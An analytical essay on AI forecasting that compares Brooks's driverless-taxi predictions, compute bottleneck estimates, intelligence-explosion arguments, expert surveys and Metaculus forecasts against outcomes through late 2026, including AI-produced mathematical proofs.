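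Most of Rodney Brooks's own predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Like Elliot Gold's remark that picture phones were at least ten years away, such a forecast can be wrong only if the technology comes early, which makes it easy for a pessimist to score well. Brooks did get one wrong in this way. He predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but by the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like that, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a plain miss, because people help the cars remotely. Judged by what a passenger can buy, though, his error was at least as large as the companies' errors, in the opposite direction.

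Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared the prediction safe because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a year. By November, Waymo was in 13 areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) and 15 according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Brooks is probably right, since Waymo would still have to more than triple its coverage in 2027.

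His view of Tesla has held up less well. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in one week that October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard, slightly more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring. Nationally, Waymo still drove about seven times as far.

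### What held the cars back

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. If we date the driverless car from its first demonstration, it is almost forty years old. For the first 25 years the bottleneck was probably vision, since computers could not reliably name the objects in a photograph until 2012.

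By 2017 the missing part was proof of safety. Dan Ammann, the president of General Motors, said it would be "the deciding factor" in when the company took the driver out, according to Fortune (2017). An analyst could have estimated how long proof might take from a calculation in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published a year before General Motors gave its date. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that driverless cars do better, a company whose cars had killed nobody would need about 3 / 1.1 × 100 million miles, or roughly 275 million. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026.

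Waymo didn't have to wait that long to open its service, because less serious crashes are much more common than deaths and so provide evidence sooner. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). A forecaster who treated 275 million miles as the bottleneck would have predicted the opening several years too late.

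Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, failed for a different reason. It was the first to run a regular service in the middle of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person who had just been hit by another vehicle, an accident that no list of missing parts would have included. Brooks says the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

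Since then Waymo's main obstacle has been unusual situations. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that cars blocked intersections while they waited. Waymo also employs agents to talk to passengers and pays gig workers for jobs such as closing a door left open. The cost of these workers reduces the saving from having no driver, which was the reason to expect cheap taxis.

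Freeways have been harder than city streets, although the cars were first demonstrated on freeways. Waymo began selling freeway rides in California in November 2025. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company stopped them nationwide in May 2026 after problems in construction zones and brought them back from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. In another incident, a car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them.

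The regulator acted because the cars had driven into road works, so the bottleneck was not simply regulatory. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, but that was not enough to prevent the regulator's action. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. If he is right, a forecaster who expected them to expand once they matched human drivers set the threshold too low.

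The service is also still tiny. Waymo drives 3.9 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion a year, so it accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. Its mileage would have to double 13 times to reach half of all miles, which would take until about 2039 even if it doubled every year.

### Power, chips and data

The physical limits on AI are easier to quantify. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how much computing each limit alone would allow a developer to use in training a single model by 2030. It compared each result with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The last column below shows when training computing would reach each limit if it kept growing about fourfold a year from that date.

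| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 | Trend reaches it in |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times GPT-4 | Late 2029 |
| Chip production | 50,000 times | Early 2031 |
| Training data | 80,000 times | Mid-2031 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 1,000,000 times | Early 2033 |

Each estimate has a wide range, but fast growth makes this matter less. The loosest limit is a hundred times higher than the tightest, and the trend covers that distance in little more than three years. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028 can therefore mostly ignore these limits, but someone who expects one in 2035 has to account for them. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such growth would take.

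The best objection is that a limit on computing would slow AI without stopping it. If training runs stopped growing but better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed to about a third each year, the effective computing behind the best model would double about 1.6 times a year instead of 3.6. A capability due two years after the limit began would instead arrive after about four and a half years. The delay would be longer if researchers need ever more computing to find better algorithms, which they probably do to some extent.

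Data may be the least restrictive bottleneck, since models that learn by trial and error generate their own examples. A shortage of data could still slow progress on skills that a program can't grade, such as judging which research questions matter.

### Whether AI can clear its own bottlenecks

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, think AI could remove obstacles faster than new ones appear, because AI systems doing research could improve AI software without waiting for new chips or power stations. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

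Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers a company can run rises in proportion to the efficiency of its software. Each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), but it also doubles the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

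Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate *r* at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, close to the 10 percent in *AI 2027*. At 3.6 it takes 39 percent less, and at 0.4 it takes almost three times as long. The range includes both an explosion and a stall, so the argument shows that rapid acceleration is possible, but not when it would happen.

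The strongest reply is that researchers also need computing to run experiments, and extra researchers can't fully replace it. Economists have a standard formula for inputs like these. If labour and computing matter equally and substitute poorly, with computing fixed, multiplying research labour by *L* multiplies the speed of progress by

(½ + ½ × *L*^(−½))^(−2)

The speed never exceeds 4, however large *L* becomes. If the two inputs substitute more easily, it might instead grow as the square root of *L*, without limit.

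| Research labour | Speed with a ceiling | Speed without one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited |

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is consistent with both columns. The two possibilities differ noticeably only at much larger amounts of research labour, so the acceleration seen so far can't show whether there is a ceiling.

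In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that economists estimated such ceilings for much broader parts of the economy, and that AI researchers short of computing power could run smaller experiments and choose them better. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how readily labour can replace computing power. They found that it could do so readily under one reasonable set-up and hardly at all under another.

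If software progress did hit a ceiling, AI might still help design better chips and eventually build more factories to make them. But factories take years to build, so adding computing power would take longer than improving software.

### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

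In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan set out the historical evidence, including the slow spread of the electric motor. They also cited a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the survey is better evidence of how adoption starts than of how much people use AI now.

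The electric motor may be a poor guide to how soon firms will benefit from AI. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machines to benefit from the motor, whereas an AI agent can work with the documents, email and software that an office already has. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that don't. AI companies have especially little organisational change to wait for, because they understand the models, need no outside permission to use them on their own code, and gain directly from each improvement.

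Driverless taxis only partly support the argument. They have spread slowly, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect, but passengers hardly had to change anything. In Austin and Atlanta, people got a Waymo through the Uber app they already used. The delays came mostly from unreliable driving in unusual situations and from the work of building fleets city by city. Where AI makes dangerous mistakes, slow adoption may be partly a capability problem.

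### A test on real paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring economic usefulness than most tests do. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

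The best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same announcement lists about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best score roughly doubled in one release. The odds of passing rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If they kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 90 percent around September 2027, but this extrapolates from only two points, and the remaining projects may be harder than the trend implies.

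The rise in success rates affects whether a client should try an agent before hiring a professional. Suppose the professional charges *H*, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and running the agent and checking its work costs *c*. Trying the agent first and hiring the professional if it fails costs *c* + (1 − *p*) × *H* on average, which is less than *H* when *c* is below *p* × *H*. For a $200 project, the agent was worth trying in October 2025 only if running and checking it cost less than $5. By November 2026 that limit had risen to $83. In thirteen months, agents went from almost never worth trying to often worth trying, provided that the client can recognise bad work.

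That condition limits what the index shows about diffusion. A client who can't tell a sound building plan from a flawed one gains little from a 41 percent success rate, and checking may cost more than $83 where mistakes are expensive. The index uses self-contained projects with a complete brief, whereas many jobs consist largely of finding out what the client wants, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for the result. This may be why the same model failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The index also measures what agents can do in a test, so it doesn't show whether clients are hiring them.

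### When AI can do a job and when it does it

Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by mixing up processes that run at different speeds. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, that software typically takes twenty years or more to reach wide use, and that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale deployment to reshape the economy. His software example is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012.

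Chatbots are a strong counterexample to his figure for software, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within three years of ChatGPT's release in 2022. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one, so their popularity is weaker evidence against his fifty-year figure. A commenter suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. He may be right, but a handful of past technologies can't establish a minimum deployment time for one that could do some of the work of deploying itself.

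The obstacles bear differently on the date of a capability and the date of its wide effects.

| Bottleneck | Date an AI can do the work | Date it has wide effects |
|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | Matters for dates after about 2030 | Matters throughout, because every user needs computing |
| Computing for experiments | May cap the speed of automated research | Matters mainly through the capability |
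| Judgement on open-ended tasks | Matters most for an AI researcher | Limits which jobs AI can take over |
| Proof of reliability | Hardly matters | Matters most where mistakes are dangerous |
| Checking, reorganisation and law | Hardly matters | Probably the longest delay in most industries |

A forecaster can use trends in test results for the middle column, but not for the last one. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effects, but her method estimated only when a developer could afford to train it. She would have had to estimate the delay between training and those effects separately. If an AI that can do most office work arrives in 2029, its wide effects would come in 2034 with a five-year delay, or in 2049 with Brooks's twenty-year delay. That fifteen-year difference is much larger than the one that comes from assuming time horizons double every seven months rather than every four.

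The delay between an AI capability and its adoption should be shortest in AI research, where the developer of the model is also its first user. A forecast of when AI will speed up AI research can therefore rely mainly on the capability's arrival date, while a forecast of unemployment or economic growth has to add the time everyone else takes to adopt it.

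## Asking experts when AI will arrive

Forecasters who use trends or bottlenecks have to defend each step of their calculation. People who run surveys avoid this by asking AI researchers for a year and reporting the median answer. The method goes back at least to 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right that it would not come before 2022, but they had given only a minimum, as Elliot Gold did for picture phones.

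In this section, as in most of the surveys, a capability arrives when an AI system could do the work, even if nobody uses it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of expert surveys. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The third survey, in October 2023, covered six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent.

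Some respondents answered a question about tasks and others answered one about occupations. The task question defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question defined full automation of labor as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

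| Survey | All tasks: 10% chance | All tasks: 50% chance | All occupations: 10% chance | All occupations: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Automating every task and automating every occupation are nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet in 2023 the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents may have taken the occupation question to be about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. They had also just estimated when four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, could be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last. This may have made them think of the occupations slowest to be automated, as a forecaster looking for bottlenecks would, while people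 asked about "every task" probably pictured a typical task.

A smaller change of wording also mattered. Half the respondents gave the year in which they expected a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, and the others gave the chance of arrival within a set number of years. For all tasks, the 50 percent chance was 17 years away (2040) under the first wording and 34 years away (2057) under the second. AI Impacts weighted them equally to get 2047. The 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 results. The forecast still moved closer between the surveys, because even the second wording gave a shorter wait than the combined figure of 2022.

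### Who answers

Surveys that ask different people get different dates. Respondents to a 2012 and 2013 survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, at least ten years before the 2016 survey's date. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field that works on building it, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates. In a later survey that included AI and robotics researchers, online readers of an article about a poker program gave a median of 2039, far earlier than the researchers did.

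Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

The low response rates are normal for a survey of this size, but a large sample doesn't correct for them if the people who ignore the email think differently from those who answer it. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI, and paid respondents $50 after a trial showed that payment brought more replies. It found no sign of a large bias. The surveyed researchers' lack of forecasting skill is probably a bigger problem, since nobody checks their dates against outcomes for decades, and experts in general are overconfident about dates.

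### A tournament with a score

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields. The others were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events. The institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

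Four of them were about AI. The table gives the average probability each group had put on what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

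The Olympiad is an annual contest for some of the world's best school students. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of its six problems, which shocked mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Both groups had put most of their probability on slower progress on all four questions, although the four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all depended on the same improvement in language models. An event with a 2.3 percent chance also does sometimes happen.

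The AI experts did better than the superforecasters here, perhaps because experts in general expected more change. That made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

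Neither the typical member of either group nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Even so, it agrees with Mullins's finding that trends predict dates better than expert judgement does.

### The panel and Metaculus

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly over three years. The round of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster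 in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Those dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional forecast reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI is therefore about seven years too early.

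The question was also when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which may be well after the capability arrives. Four years after Microsoft's result, speech researchers were still predicting that human accuracy would arrive in 2030. Such questions are easy to misreport. The institute misread one in its first report and revised the report after a reader pointed this out, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

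Some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked. In April 2026, the longest METR time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the older of the two rates that forecasters use. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The same experts gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so their two answers are consistent only if the doubling time rose to more than two years right after 2026. Nothing in the trend suggested such a slowdown. Naam's estimate for September is already 26.7 hours. METR's tests become unreliable at such lengths, but if the estimate is roughly right, the forecast the experts made that spring was about four years too late.

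On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and have them scored, people predict when a "weakly general" and a fully general AI system will arrive. To count as weakly general, a system must pass a fixed list of tests, including a kind of Turing test and an old video game.

| Question | Forecast stored | Median date | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | December 2024 | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
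| Weakly general AI | July 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| General AI | July 2026 | November 2030 | Not given here |

The rows come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and the site's list of questions. Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about twenty years before the panel does. Metaculus and the panel define it differently, and people interested enough in AI to forecast it on a website may expect it sooner.

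Metaculus forecasters have also been too early. At one point their median date for weakly general AI was January 2026 (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*), and the question was still open six months after that date. This may be partly because nobody has an incentive to run one system through the question's list of tests.

### Mathematics came decades early

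AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents about 39 tasks. They expected the longest wait for AI to solve a problem from a list of long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human help. They gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years, by 2050, and of proving theorems good enough for the top journals within 22 years, by 2045.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were fully solved and that an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. The model worked from a list, which closely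 matches the survey's wording.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem and probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

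The survey's timing error is therefore −24 years for the long-standing problem and about −19 years for publishable theorems. The researchers forecast a wait for the long-standing problem that was nine times as long as the actual one. AT&T's forecast wait for the Picturephone was too short by a factor of four.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21 percent).

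Experts were still divided a year before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 round of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower. If the chance is the same every year, 81 percent implies roughly a one in ten chance in the first year and 30 percent implies roughly one in forty, so even the optimists would have been surprised.

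The 2023 respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it solved a famous math problem, but nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that can do the wiring. Because a program can check each mathematical proof, an error in forecasting mathematics is weaker evidence about jobs whose results nobody can check automatically. The panel's definition of AGI includes many such jobs.

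Not all older forecasts have been too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right". It appeared before the mathematical results of 2026. When a milestone's predicted date was still in the future, the article could count it as early if AI had already reached it, but could not yet count it as late.

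Forecasting errors have been more lopsided over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it. What they said would take six months took six to 18 months. Todd also scored his own forecasts and found them too slow.

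### Learning or overreaction

Forecasters who have taken in all the evidence cannot predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Several revisions in a row in the same direction therefore suggest that forecasters are reacting too little to new evidence, and frequent reversals suggest that they are reacting too much. The best number to follow is the probability of arrival by a fixed year, because a median date moves later whenever a year passes without the technology.

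The record is too short for a firm answer. Researchers who answered the 2016 survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076 when asked again in 2019, while people contacted for the first time said 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)). The jump to 2047 came in 2023, after ChatGPT. The larger sample didn't cause this change, since respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

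One detail of that jump does look like overreaction. The expected waits for all tasks and for all occupations both shrank by about 35 percent between 2022 and 2023. But the dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, most of them expected within ten years, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents changed their forecasts much more for the distant future than for the near future, which they knew most about. A general change of mood would produce this pattern.

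In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2051. They later moved their forecast up to January 2026, and it has since drifted back to September 2027. If the latest date is right, their 25-year correction overshot by less than two years.

The outcomes suggest instead that forecasters learned too slowly. If the respondents of 2023 had overreacted, their next forecasts should have been too early, but in mathematics they were too late by decades. The panel's forecasts of time horizons were still too late in spring 2026. Its superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than its experts do, although they were the more sceptical group in 2022. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, which was appropriate because they had been more wrong.

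The panel could run a better test, because it questions the same people repeatedly. It could check the following year's forecasts from the members who brought their AGI dates forward the most, including some forecasts on subjects other than mathematics and coding. If those members were learning, their forecasts should be more accurate than the other members' and err about equally in both directions. If they were overreacting, they should predict progress too early. The result would be only weak evidence about dates decades away. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

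The institute may soon be able to survey AI forecasters too. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody yet knows how far that skill extends to unusual ones, such as when an AI better than these forecasters will arrive.
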